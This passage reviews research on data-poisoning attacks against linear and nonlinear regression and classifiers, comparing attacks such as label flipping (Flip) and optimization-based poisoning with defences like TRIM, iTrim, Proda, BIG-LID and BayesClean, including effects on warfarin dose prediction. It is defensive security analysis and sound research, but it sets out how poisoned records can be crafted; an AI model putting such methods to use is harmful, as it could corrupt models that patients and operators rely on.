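Poisoning raised the MSE to as much as 155.7 times its clean value. The strongest attack on ridge regression with the house data raised it about 60-fold. For LASSO on house prices, the MSE reached 0.369. A model that predicted the middle of the range for every house would do better, with an MSE of at most 0.25.

That value is the same at 12, 16 and 20 percent, so the last 53 false records did no further damage. The plateau may reflect a limit of the search rather than of the model, because the search adjusts one record at a time and can get stuck. The weaker attack with boundary flipping still grew stronger between 12 and 20 percent.

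The effect of poisoning on the loan data looks small compared with these results. Jagielski and colleagues note that the loan data don't fit a linear model well, so the error was already high without poison. They suggest that poison has more effect when the clean records lie close to the fitted line, because the poisoned records can then lie further from them.

In the warfarin experiment, 20 percent poison changed the dose predicted by LASSO by at least 139 percent for half of the patients and by at least 359 percent for a tenth. For ridge regression, the figures were 151 and 460 percent. The paper's text calls some of these figures averages, but its table lists them as quantiles, so they are minimums for the patients concerned. A dose can't fall by more than 100 percent, so unless the models predicted negative doses, half of the patients would have received more than twice their original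 dose.

At 8 percent poison, half of the patients saw a 75 percent change. That is about half of the change at 20 percent poison, which takes about three times as many false records. The line with one weight behaves similarly under its worst attack. Its slope drops by 21 percent at 8 percent poison and by 43 percent at 20 percent.

### Why the experiments stop at 20 percent

Jagielski and colleagues set the 20 percent limit in their threat model, which defines what the attacker can do. In their examples, an attacker can pose as only some of the participants in crowdsourcing, or send only some of the traffic in network monitoring, and so controls only a small share of the data. Much of the earlier work they cite for the limit concerns classifiers, so the limit didn't come from any property of linear regression.

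The threat model's 20 percent limit is the most poison an attacker could plausibly add. It does not imply that linear regression withstands smaller amounts, and the results at 8 percent contradict that idea.

### TRIM

TRIM, the defence from the 2018 study, finds the worst-fitting records by refitting the model repeatedly. Suppose the training set has 1,000 clean records and 200 false ones. TRIM picks 1,000 of the 1,200 at random and fits the model to them. It then calculates the error on each of the 1,200 records, keeps the 1,000 with the smallest errors, and refits. It repeats the selection and refitting until the total error on the kept records stops falling. Neither step can increase that error, and there are only finitely many ways to choose 1,000 records, so the procedure always ends.

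Its guarantee follows from a short argument. If TRIM finds the best possible selection, the total squared error on the 1,000 kept records is no higher than the clean model's total on the 1,000 clean ones, because TRIM could have selected exactly those. At most 200 of the kept records are false, so at least 800 are clean. Even if those 800 account for the entire total, their average error is at most 1,000/800 = 1.25 times the clean MSE. (For least squares this is the whole argument. The other methods add their penalty term to the bound.)

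The bound of 1.25 covers only the 800 clean records that the model fits well. Predictions on the other 200 could be much worse. Jagielski and colleagues argue that any large subset of the clean data should give roughly the same error as the whole. That is reasonable for a random subset, but TRIM selects records because the model fits them well. The bound also assumes that TRIM finds the best possible selection, but repeated refitting may settle on a worse one.

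In the experiments, TRIM nearly always kept the MSE within 1 percent of the clean value. Older methods from robust statistics did far worse. Huber regression, which counts large errors in proportion to their size rather than their square, had more than three times the MSE of an undefended ridge model on house prices. RANSAC, which fits models to many random subsets and looks for one that agrees with most of the data, had an MSE 4.66 times the clean value. Both methods look for outliers, but the poison in these attacks resembles ordinary records.

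Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, could not reproduce TRIM's results and found a likely reason in the released code. The code placed the false records after the clean ones, and TRIM started from the first n rows instead of a random selection, so its first fit used exactly the clean data. After they shuffled the rows, TRIM's error on house prices was still 38 to 70 percent lower than that of an undefended ridge model, depending on the attack. But TRIM reduced the error by less than 2 percent on the loan data, and increased it by up to 32 percent on simulated radio signals. TRIM's near-perfect results in 2018 are therefore poor evidence that linear regression can safely tolerate 20 percent poison.

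TRIM also needs the number of clean records, or at least an estimate of it. Müller and colleagues later published an improved version to deal with this problem. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) points out that a wrong estimate can harm models trained on clean data as well as those trained on poisoned data.

### The same ceiling in later studies

Weerasinghe and colleagues let the attacker poison up to 20 percent of the training data, "in line with prior works", and cited the 2018 study. They wrote that a higher percentage would be unrealistic, both as a test of a learner and as an assumption about an attacker. They used more data than the 2018 study, with 840 clean records for houses and loans, so poisoning 20 percent of the combined set meant adding 210 false records.

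The paper tested the 2018 optimization attack against ridge regression on five datasets. It reports that the mean squared error rose by 25.6 percent on house prices, 0.50 percent on loans, 0.46 percent on data from a simulated power grid and 20.75 percent on a small dataset about computer hardware. These figures can't be percentages and are more likely multiples of the clean error, which would mean that the error rose by about 25 times its clean value on house prices and by half on loans. If the error on house prices had risen by only 25.6 percent, the 87 percent reduction that the paper reports for its own defence would have left it at a sixth of its clean value, yet the defence made little difference when there was no poison.

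On that reading, the same attack on the same method, with the same numbers of clean and false records, did about fifty times as much relative damage on one dataset as on the other. Part of that gap probably comes from the loan data's higher clean error, which makes any added error a smaller multiple. Even so, a gap this large shows that the percentage of poison alone does little to determine the damage.

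In the experiment on simulated radio signals, the model assigns each transmitter a risk score between 0 and 1, and a high score marks a suspected hostile agent. At 20 percent poison, the scores of 46 percent of the transmitters changed by at least a tenth, and those of 11 percent by half.

Weerasinghe and colleagues also trained a neural network on the poison they had built for ridge regression. Its average error was 6 to 25 percent higher than undefended ridge's on four datasets and 47 percent lower on the hardware data. They didn't intend this to compare the two models, and the figures don't separate the poison's effect from differences between the models that existed before poisoning.

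The other follow-up, *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), shares an author with the 2018 study. It repeats that study's reasons for the ceiling almost point by point and tests the same rates, from 4 to 20 percent in steps of 4. Its new attack maximizes the error on the clean and false records together, whereas the 2018 attack considers only clean data. At 20 percent poison, the new attack gave a higher MSE than the 2018 attack in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four linear methods. The table shows the results for LASSO.

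| Data | Clean MSE | 2018 attack | Wen and colleagues' attack | Highest multiple of clean MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.030 | 0.085 | 0.10 | 3.3 |
| Loans | 0.038 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 2.5 |
| Warfarin | 0.036 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.015 | 0.049 | 0.15 | 10 |

These multiples are far below 155.7. On house prices, LASSO reached an MSE of 0.369 at 20 percent poison in the original study but only 0.085 when Wen and colleagues ran what they describe as the same attack. Different attack settings could explain much of the gap, since the original study's own versions ranged from 0.052 to 0.369. The newer attack's advantage is also uncertain, because Wen and colleagues describe the MSE as the model's error on the training data. If that data includes the poison, part of the increase comes from errors on invented records, which do no harm.

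Their defence, Proda, depends even more directly on the poison fraction than TRIM does. It draws many small groups of records at random, so that at least one group is almost certain to contain no poison, fits a line to each group, and uses the lines to find a consistent set of n records. If a fraction f of the data is poisoned, a group of 50 records is clean with probability of about (1 − f)⁵⁰. At 4 percent poison, about one group in eight is clean. At 20 percent, only about one in 70,000 is, and the defender needs about 800,000 groups to be almost certain of a clean one. Each group must also contain more records than there are features, which makes the method impractical for 275 features. Wen and colleagues tested it on only the first three to eight features of each dataset.

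Wen and colleagues calculated Proda's error only on the records that the defence had kept, which it chose because they fit well. On house prices with 20 percent poison, the MSE after the defence was 0.005, compared with 0.03 for the clean data. This lower error doesn't show how well the defended model predicts the price of a new house.

When the defender doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned, Wen and colleagues recommend assuming 20 percent, the same figure used as a limit on attacks. Holistic AI's library for testing models also sets the proportion of poisoned points in its regression attack to 0.2 by default.

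### Linear regression since 2025

Recent work has sought stronger attacks and proofs of how close they come to the worst case. The 2018 attack treats every feature as a number between 0 and 1, so a false record could place a house partly in one neighbourhood and partly in another, and a simple check would catch it. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, require each false record to belong to exactly one category. They rewrite the two-level problem as a single optimization problem with yes-or-no variables and test the attack on house prices.

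*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) reports that Suvak and colleagues (2026) attack linear regression by choosing the features of the false records, and that their attacks outperform an older benchmark. The paper itself applies global optimization, which looks for the best solution overall and not just nearby, to logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Such methods could eventually show whether a plateau like the one at 0.369 is real.

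Researchers have a good estimate of the worst case for one narrow use of linear regression, in which some databases fit a line to predict where a key, such as a customer number, sits in a sorted list. The attacker can insert false keys but can't choose their labels, because a key's label is its position in the list. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) derives an upper limit on the MSE that any such attack can cause. With 10 percent poison, the attack it tests reached more than 91 percent of that limit on average across different numbers of keys, and 64 percent in the worst run. The limit is looser when the keys are densely packed, because the proof allows duplicate keys, which the real attacker can't use.

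Another 2026 study, *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, plants an artificial feature in the training data of a linear model that recognizes handwritten digits. As the poison fraction grows, the attack succeeds slightly more often and ordinary accuracy slowly falls. The attacker wants the model to have a hidden response to the planted feature, so the result provides little evidence of how much poison it takes to ruin a linear model's predictions in general.

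## Experiments that put linear and nonlinear regression under the same attack

To find out whether linearity protects a model from poisoning, researchers have to train linear and nonlinear models on the same poisoned data and compare the damage. Müller and colleagues did this in 2020 with seven models and 26 datasets. They found that poisoning damaged linear and nonlinear models about equally, except for two models designed to resist outliers.

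### Seven models and one set of false records

The linear methods were ridge regression, LASSO, the elastic net and Huber regression. The nonlinear ones were a neural network, kernel ridge regression and support vector regression, which ignores small errors and counts larger ones in proportion to their size. The warfarin, loan and house-price data came from Jagielski and colleagues, and the other 23 datasets came from two public collections. The datasets had 2 to 248 features, and the researchers used at most 10,000 records from each.

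The attacker received a quarter of each dataset as substitute data, and the rest was split into 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing. The attacker added poisoned records equal to 2 to 10 percent of the clean training records, in steps of 2 percentage points. About 3,300 of the 5,528 warfarin patients were in the training set, so 2 percent poison meant about 66 fake patient records.

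All seven models trained on the same false records. The researchers retuned every model's settings on each poisoned dataset by cross-validation, which tests each setting on records held back from training. The held-back records also contained poison, so the tuning may have favoured settings that fit the poison.

This design treats the models equally, but it doesn't test each one against the attack that would harm it most. The 2018 optimization attack tailors its false records to a linear model and might have harmed the linear models more than the shared attack did. Müller and colleagues did not use it because it requires solving a system of equations, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of parameters, which makes the attack infeasible for large neural networks.

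### Poison in empty corners

The statistical attack, which places its false records at the corners of the permitted range, harms linear models but had almost no effect on the nonlinear ones. With 10 percent of this poison, the neural network's MSE rose 8 percent, from 0.051 to 0.055. Kernel ridge regression and support vector regression behaved similarly. The paper labels the neural network's values as MSEs, but they may not be, because most models had a clean MSE of about 0.003 and the supplement describes the same result as a mean absolute error.

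The attack fails against the nonlinear model because real records rarely lie in the corners of the feature space. A nonlinear model can fit the false records there without changing its predictions elsewhere, while a linear model has to change weights that it also uses for real patients.

This effect can be strong in kernel ridge regression. If a real record lies in the middle of the range on each of 40 features, its squared distance from any corner is 40 × 0.5² = 10. With γ = 1, its similarity to a false record at that corner is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. Even if training gives the false record a coefficient of 1, it changes the prediction for the real record by only about 0.00005. The effect is weaker for yes-or-no features, because real records also have values of 0 or 1 there, though false records may still combine those values in ways that no real record does.

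### Wrong labels on ordinary records

Müller and colleagues therefore designed an attack, called Flip, that leaves the features unchanged. It copies records from the substitute data and moves each label to the opposite end of the permitted range, starting with the labels that can move furthest. On a scale from 0 to 1, a patient's dose of 0.05 becomes 1.

These false records lie among real ones with similar features and very different labels, so a flexible model can't fit them separately without affecting its predictions for real patients. Suppose that 98 real patients with nearly the same features need a dose of 0.1, and the attacker adds two false patients with a dose of 1. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.118. With ten false patients instead of two, the average rises to 0.183. False records can cluster like this even when they make up a small share of the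 whole training set, because Flip picks the most extreme labels, and patients who need similar doses often have similar features.

Averaged over all seven models, Flip did more damage than the statistical attack on all 26 datasets, according to the paper. The statistical attack barely affects three of those models, which lowers its average, so Flip's higher average doesn't show that Flip is the stronger attack against linear models.

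### Two percent poison in the warfarin data

The table shows the mean absolute error of each model's dose predictions before and after the researchers added 2 percent poison with Flip.

| Model | Type | Clean error | Error with 2% poison | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | Linear | 8.49 | 11.20 | 32% |
| Elastic net | Linear | 8.52 | 11.07 | 30% |
| Ridge regression | Linear | 8.49 | 10.99 | 29% |
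| Huber regression | Linear | 8.40 | 8.46 | 1% |
| Kernel ridge regression | Nonlinear | 8.41 | 10.98 | 31% |
| Neural network | Nonlinear | 10.05 | 12.33 | 23% |
| Support vector regression | Nonlinear | 10.85 | 12.52 | 15% |

Ridge regression and kernel ridge regression are the most informative pair to compare. Both minimize squared error with the same kind of penalty on large weights, and they differ only in whether they use the original features or similarities between records. Poisoning raised the error by 2.50 for ridge regression and 2.57 for kernel ridge regression. The table gives no margins of error, but a difference this small is probably meaningless.

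Comparing these two models is still a weak test of how poisoning affects a strongly curved model. The two were almost equally accurate on clean data, so a straight line seems to describe warfarin doses about as well as a curve. Cross-validation may also have chosen a small γ, which would make the kernel model nearly linear over the range of the data.

The neural network's error rose by a smaller percentage than the errors of ridge regression, LASSO and the elastic net, partly because its error without poisoning was higher. Its absolute increase was 2.28, not much less than theirs.

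### From 2 to 10 percent

Averaged over all 26 datasets, MSE grew roughly linearly with the amount of poison for every model except Huber and support vector regression, and most models' MSE doubled at 4 percent poison. Linear growth implies that MSE at 2 percent is 1.5 times its clean value, which agrees with the abstract's "150 percent".

The warfarin errors rose by only about 30 percent for most models because the table reports absolute errors. If every patient's error grew by 30 percent, the MSE would rise to 1.3² = 1.69 times its clean value. The abstract doesn't specify which datasets its figure covers, but the damage is similar in size in the two results.

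The added MSE grows linearly with the poison ratio here, but with its square in the example of a line with one weight. The wrong labels may be acting partly as noise. If 4 percent poison adds labels that are wrong by about 0.9, it raises the variance of the labels by about 0.03. In least squares with d weights and n records, roughly d/n of this variance carries over to the predictions. For the warfarin data, with 177 features and 3,300 training records, that would add about 0.0016 to the MSE before any penalty on the weights reduces it. This part of the damage grows in proportion to the amount of poison and depends on the number of weights per record, which can be high in a linear model too.

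### The loss function matters more than linearity

Linear Huber regression and nonlinear support vector regression both resisted the poison better than the other models. Neither squares large errors. Suppose a model's typical error is 0.055 (an MSE of 0.003) and a false label is off by 0.9. Under squared error, the false record's pull on the fit is proportional to 0.9. Huber regression, with the common cap of 1.35 times the typical error, reduces that to 0.074, about a twelfth as much.

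How well Huber regression protects against poisoning depends on whether the attack controls the features. It did badly in the 2018 experiments, where the attack also chose the features of its false records. It is well suited to resisting Flip, which leaves the features of real records unchanged.

The same false records harmed most of the linear models about as much as the nonlinear ones, so the experiment can't support a claim that an attacker needs fewer poisoned points against nonlinear models.

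### A claim about "far fewer" points

Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues make that claim in *Closing the BIG-LID* (2021), which adapts the 2018 optimization attack to nonlinear regression. They note that earlier work on linear regression considered up to 20 percent poison, and write that in nonlinear conditions an attacker could do considerable damage with "far fewer poisoned points". Their own experiments use up to 10 percent. But the 20 percent was a limit on the attacker's budget, and linear models suffered at much lower amounts, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether linearity affects the number of points an attacker needs.

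The models in the study first transform the features with a nonlinear function, such as a polynomial, and then apply ridge regression to the result. The attacker knows the training data and the learning method. The attacker creates each false record by copying a real one and may change the copy only slightly.

In Weerasinghe and colleagues' experiments, poisoning 10 percent of the training data raised the undefended model's MSE by 7.4 percent on household appliance data, 24.4 percent on house prices and 28.8 percent on heart disease. This damage is modest compared with that in Müller and colleagues' experiments, where 2 percent poison raised the average MSE of most linear models by about half. The datasets differ, but the permitted range probably explains much of the contrast. A Flip record can move its label across the whole scale, while the limit in Weerasinghe and colleagues' experiments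 seems to have been 0.1.

The study also tries to compare linear and nonlinear models directly. It varies the ridge penalty from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁴, treating a model with a weak penalty as nonlinear and one with a strong penalty as linear. The attack does less damage as the penalty grows, so the study concludes that nonlinear models are easier to attack.

But a strong penalty doesn't turn a curve into a sloping line. It shrinks all the weights towards zero, until the model predicts roughly the average training label for everybody. The line with one weight is linear at any penalty, and it shows the same pattern. Without a penalty, 20 percent poison at (1, 0) lowers its slope from 1 to 0.57. If λ is the size of the penalty, the slope becomes

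w = (n/3) / (n/3 + p + λ(n + p))

With λ = 10, the clean slope is 0.032 and the poisoned slope is 0.025. The poison barely changes this line, but the line has almost no predictive value.

Weerasinghe and colleagues explain their result by saying that nonlinear models have higher variance, meaning that they follow the particular training records more closely. This is plausible, but a linear model can have high variance too, especially when it has as few records per weight as the 2018 house-price models did.

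### Deep networks in the 2026 study

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* gives stronger evidence that nonlinear models are more vulnerable. The researchers attacked linear regression on four datasets, covering loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances. They attacked neural networks with two hidden layers on only the loan and heart disease data. They found larger errors in the networks than in linear regression, and suggest that the networks are "more vulnerable to the poisoning attack".

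The attacker knows the training data and the model, and tries both to raise the model's error and to avoid detection. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much each aim counts. At 1, the attacker tries only to raise the error, while at 0.1, avoiding detection dominates and the false records stay close to the real ones.

The study tested seven amounts of poison, from 0 to 45 percent of the training set. The researchers added poison in batches whose sizes imply steps of about 7.5 percent, so they tested nothing near 2 percent. The false records replaced real ones, so at 45 percent the loan training set had lost about 1,500 of its 3,361 real records.

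The error measure is the *normalized mean squared error*, the MSE divided by the average squared label in the test data. If the labels average zero, as they roughly do after the kind of scaling the researchers describe, a value of 1 means the model does no better than always predicting the average label. Each result is an average over ten random splits of the data.

This comparison is better than the one by Müller and colleagues in one respect, because each model faced poison made specifically for it. But the conclusion rests on the final error under attack. The paper plots the two models' errors with and without poison but doesn't state their values, and it doesn't compare how much each model's error increased. A network that was less accurate before the attack could have the larger final error without being easier to poison. This happened with the warfarin data, where 2 percent poison left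 the neural network with an error of 12.33 and ridge regression with 10.99, although the network's error had grown by less.

The models also trained for different lengths of time. Linear regression trained for 30 steps on the loan data and 40 on the heart disease data, while the network trained for 90 and 100. The linear model's weights all start at zero, so stopping early has much the same effect as a penalty on large weights. At the study's step size, a weight on a single feature with a variance of 1 covers 96 percent of the distance to its final value in 30 steps. In a direction where the data have a variance of only 0.1, the weights cover 26 percent in 30 steps and would cover 60 percent in 90. The network's weights don't follow such a simple formula. The short training may have reduced the poison's effect on linear regression.

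The search for harmful records also ran for more rounds on the networks, with 150 versus 120 on the loan data and 80 versus 50 on the heart disease data. A network may need more rounds for an equally good attack, so the difference doesn't necessarily favour either side, but the paper doesn't check whether the two attacks came equally close to the worst case.

The researchers may still be right despite these differences. A network can fit false records more closely than a line can, and the result is consistent with that. A convincing test would report the clean errors, train both kinds of model until their errors stop falling, and include poison fractions of a few percent.

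### Estimating the amount of poison

TRIM, which keeps the records that fit best, needs an estimate of what share of the data is poisoned, which defenders usually don't have. Müller and colleagues poisoned the warfarin, loan and house-price data at 4 percent and ran TRIM with estimates from 0 to 10 percent. Test error was lowest when the estimate was correct. TRIM left poison in the data when the estimate was too low and removed real records that the model needed when it was too high. Cross-validation can't reliably find the right value, because the held-back records may also be poisoned.

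Their own version, iTrim, estimates the amount from the training error. It runs TRIM with increasing guesses and calculates the error on the records it keeps each time. While false records remain, each larger guess removes some of them and the error falls steeply. Once they are gone, larger guesses remove only real records and the error hardly changes.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 real records with an average squared error of 0.003 and 40 false ones with a squared error of 0.8 each. If we ignore changes in the fit, the training errors are roughly as follows.

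| Guess | Records kept | False records left | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,040 | 40 | 0.034 |
| 2% | 1,020 | 20 | 0.019 |
| 4% | 1,000 | 0 | 0.003 |
| 6% | 981 | 0 | 0.0026 |

iTrim selects the first guess at which the error differs from the previous one by less than a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.001. In this example the rule selects 6 percent, one step above the true value, and discards 19 real records along with the 40 false ones. Read literally, the rule can never select 0 percent, because there is no earlier guess to compare it with. It therefore removes a few records even from clean data.

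Losing a few real records did little harm in the experiments. On the warfarin data with 2 percent poison, iTrim reduced the median error of the seven models from 11.07 to 8.51, almost the clean value of 8.49. The neural network was slightly more accurate than on clean data, and support vector regression was 3 percent less accurate.

Across all 26 datasets, iTrim gave lower errors than TRIM, most clearly when less than 8 percent of the data was poisoned. To imitate a cautious defender, the researchers set TRIM's assumed poisoning rate to 14 percent in every test, while iTrim could select from several rates up to 14 percent. TRIM therefore discarded far too many records when there was little poison. With a more accurate rate, its errors would have been closer to iTrim's.

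### Defences against poison that fits well

TRIM and iTrim rely on false records fitting much worse than real ones. Flip produces such records, but a more cautious attacker may not. In Weerasinghe and colleagues' experiments, where the attacker could make only small changes, TRIM, RANSAC and Huber regression did worse than an undefended ridge model in most tests. The researchers attribute TRIM's failure to its removal of real records, which a nonlinear model may need more than a linear one does. Their defence, BIG-LID, reduces the influence of records that strongly affect the validation error and lie unusually far from their neighbours. With 6 percent poison, it kept the increase in MSE below 5 percent on the house-price and appliance data.

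When the researchers had the attacker also try to evade BIG-LID, the MSE rose by less than 1 percent on all three datasets. They acknowledge that the attacker's search method works poorly for this aim, so the small increase may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* found that, for both linear regression and neural networks, most defences left the model with a larger error than no defence at all when the attacker mainly tried to avoid detection. Even when the attacker aimed only to do damage, some defences of linear regression helped only if less than about 15 percent of the data was poisoned. On the loan data, the defences generally did worse for the neural network than for linear regression.

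Part of this failure comes from how the researchers set up the defences. Some defences must be told how many records to discard, and because the researchers tested up to 45 percent poison, they set this number to 40 percent of the training set in every case. At 7.5 percent poison, the real records that such a defence discards make up at least 32.5 percent of the training set. A wrong setting can't explain all of the failure, because in an artificial example where TRIM was given the correct number of false records, it still began to miss some of them at about 24 percent poison. The researchers suspect that by then the false records have pulled the line so close that real records fit as badly as false ones.

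They did not test iTrim, but false records that fit well would also weaken its estimate, because removing them would no longer reduce the training error steeply. Their own defence, BayesClean, doesn't need the poison fraction. It fits a linear model that calculates the uncertainty of each prediction, and rejects records whose labels are too far from the prediction given that uncertainty. It did better than most other defences once more than 20 to 30 percent of the data was poisoned, and about as well against damage-only attacks with little poison. Although BayesClean uses a linear model to pick out false records, it was also competitive in most tests on neural networks, where several defences increased the error.

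## Experiments on lowering a classifier's overall accuracy

Two false records among 98 similar real ones shift the average that a regression model predicts. A classifier predicts a category instead of a number, so a flexible one that picks the most common label still gives the right answer. To lower its accuracy, an attacker has to move the *decision boundary*, where the model switches from one class to the other, past real cases.

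Several studies let the attacker add poisoned points equal to 3 percent of the clean training data, which is a poison fraction of 2.9 percent. Even among linear classifiers, attacks of this size raised the error by between about 2 and 33 percentage points.

### Seven datasets with the same budget

Suya and colleagues ran four of the strongest known attacks against linear support vector machines and logistic regression. One attack estimates how a small change to each poisoned point would change the trained model. The other three start from a bad model, made by flipping labels, and search for poisoned points that move the trained model towards it. The attacker knew the training data, the learning method and the test data.

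The datasets included pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, photos of dogs and fish (Dogfish), emails from the company Enron that the model sorts into spam and legitimate mail, and census records (Adult). The researchers also filtered the Enron data in a second version, removing the 3 percent of emails closest to the decision boundary. The table gives the results for support vector machines. Its last two columns compare the distance between the classes with the spread within each class and with the attacker's permitted range.

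| Dataset | Clean error | Rise in error, in points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

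The rises for logistic regression were within 1.2 points of these. On most datasets the four attacks raised the error by similar amounts, so the dataset mattered far more than the attack. A dataset's clean error is a poor guide to its vulnerability. The filtered Enron data had the lowest clean error and the largest rise, while Adult had by far the highest clean error and a rise of only 3.2 points.

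The Dogfish result is less certain than the others. The paper gives the rise as about 9 points in its text but 7.9 in its table. Under attack, the error reached 31.8 percent on the test photos but only 6.5 percent on the clean training photos. The researchers think the attack was fitted to those test photos, because the attacker could see them and the dataset is small. With only about two poisoned photos among 1,800, the test error rose from 0.8 to 9.5 percent.

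### Separation, spread and permitted range

Suya and colleagues explain the differences using three properties of the data, all measured along the direction that the clean model uses to distinguish the classes. *Separation* is the distance between the averages of the two classes, *spread* is the standard deviation within them, and *range* is the distance between the most extreme points the attacker may submit.

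A model with one feature shows why the range matters. Half of the n clean examples are positive and lie at x = 1, and the other half are negative and lie at x = −1. The model computes wx and predicts the positive class if the result is above zero. A support vector machine chooses w using the *hinge loss*, which is max(0, 1 − wx) for a positive example and max(0, 1 + wx) for a negative one.

The attacker adds εn points, half at x = u with a negative label and half at x = −u with a positive label. While w is between 0 and 1, the total loss is

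n(1 − w) + εn(1 + wu)

Raising w slightly lowers the clean part of the loss in proportion to n and raises the poisoned part in proportion to εnu. If εu is below 1, training ends at w = 1 and the model classifies every clean example correctly. Once εu exceeds 1, w ends below zero and the model gets every clean example wrong. At a poison ratio ε of 3 percent, the attacker therefore needs u above 33. Since the separation is 2 and the range is 2u, the model misclassifies the clean examples when separation divided by range is below the poison ratio.

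Separation divided by range is well above 0.03 on the digit pairs and below 0.03 on the Enron data. The agreement is only rough because the points in real classes are spread out and have many features, so poisoned points can do partial damage long before a model flips.

How much a partial shift in the cutoff between two classes raises the error depends on how spread out the classes are. Suppose the class averages are at −3 and 3, and poisoned points move the cutoff from 0 to 1. If both classes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the error rises from 0.1 to 1.1 percent. With a standard deviation of 2, it rises from 6.7 to 9.1 percent, because more cases lie close to the cutoff.

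For normally distributed classes with a single feature and a weight restricted to 1 or −1, Suya and colleagues prove what the best attack is. It places mislabelled points at the ends of the range, and it either flips the model or shifts the cutoff. For other data they prove only an upper limit on the error:

error after poisoning ≤ clean loss + ε × (largest loss that a permitted point can have)

The clean model's total loss on the clean and poisoned data can't exceed the right-hand side. Training on both finds a model whose total loss is no higher than the clean model's. Each misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error can't exceed the loss.

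The limit is loose in practice. After tightening it, the researchers calculated that 3 percent poison could raise the error to at most about 20 percent for digits 1 and 7 and about 35 percent for Dogfish. The best attacks reached 3.6 and 8.7 percent. The digit pair may therefore be less robust than it looks. Some attacks on the Enron data did less damage with more poison, which an optimal attack would never do under the researchers' conditions.

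Another experiment tested whether allowing a wider range of poison values would increase the damage. Pixel values for digits 1 and 7 normally lie between 0 and 1. With the clean images and poisoning budget unchanged, allowing poison values up to 5 increased the rise in error from 2.4 to 7.8 percentage points, and allowing values up to 10 increased it to 15.6. With values up to 5, separation divided by range was 0.05, the same as for Dogfish, where error rose by a similar 7.9 percentage points.

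Replacing clear examples of the two digits with copies of ambiguous ones raised the damage to 8.1 points and barely changed the clean error. The replacement also halved the ratio of separation to range, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of spread. On the Enron data, a filter for outlying points narrowed the attacker's range and increased that ratio from 0.01 to 0.11, but the error still rose by 25.6 points. The remaining damage probably comes from the large spread of the emails, which the filter didn't change. Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation between these properties and vulnerability, though they suspect a causal link.

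### Linear and neural classifiers at 3 percent

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, compared linear and nonlinear classifiers on all ten MNIST digits. The linear model was logistic regression, and the nonlinear models were a small three-layer network and a convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns. They used 42,000 training images, so a 3 percent poisoning budget allowed 1,260 poisoned images.

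Their attack trains a separate network to produce the poison. This network takes clean images with their labels and alters the images but not the labels. The victim trains for 20 steps on the clean and poisoned images together. The attacking network then takes one step in the direction that most increases the victim's error on separate validation images, accounting for how the victim's weights would respond to the changed poison. After many rounds, the researchers retrain the victim from scratch and measure its accuracy on test images.

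The table compares this attack with adding mislabelled copies of clean images and with Back-gradient, an older attack that optimizes poisoned images one at a time. It includes results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Accuracy losses are in percentage points.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Loss from flipped labels | Loss from Back-gradient | Loss from the 2022 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
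| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 |
| Small network, MNIST | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 69.44% | 0.45 | not run | 4.29 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | not run | 5.54 |

On MNIST, the linear model lost the most accuracy under every attack in the table. ResNet-18 lost 5.54 points on CIFAR-10, but there is no linear model on CIFAR-10 to compare it with, so this result is not evidence that deep networks are easier to poison. Convolutional networks also lost about four times as much accuracy on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, so the images make a large difference.

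The ranking reverses if we measure damage relative to the clean error. Logistic regression's error rose from 7.65 to 10.44 percent, an increase of 36 percent. The convolutional network's error more than doubled, from 0.87 to 1.98 percent. Poisoning still caused more additional misread digits in logistic regression, but an operator who relies on the network's very low error rate might care more that it doubled.

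### Why the linear model lost more accuracy

One possible reason is that a flexible model can fit poisoned examples, or ignore them, without giving up the pattern in the clean data. The flipped labels are the best test of this because the attacker doesn't optimize anything, so the difficulty of designing a good attack on a network can't explain the results. The researchers changed some labels from y to 10 − y, so some images of a 1 were labelled 9, but most were still labelled correctly. Logistic regression can't fit the mislabelled images without changing weights that it uses for all the others. It lost 1.52 points, compared with 0.05 and 0.01 for the networks.

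The networks also withstood far more mislabelling. When the researchers added as many mislabelled images as clean ones, the small network lost 0.1 points of accuracy and the convolutional network lost 0.07. Such small losses make sense if the false labels were spread over many digits. With random false labels, about half of the images of a 1 would have the correct label, and each of the nine wrong labels would account for about 6 percent. The correct label would also be the most common one in a linear model's training data, so this result alone doesn't show that networks have an advantage.

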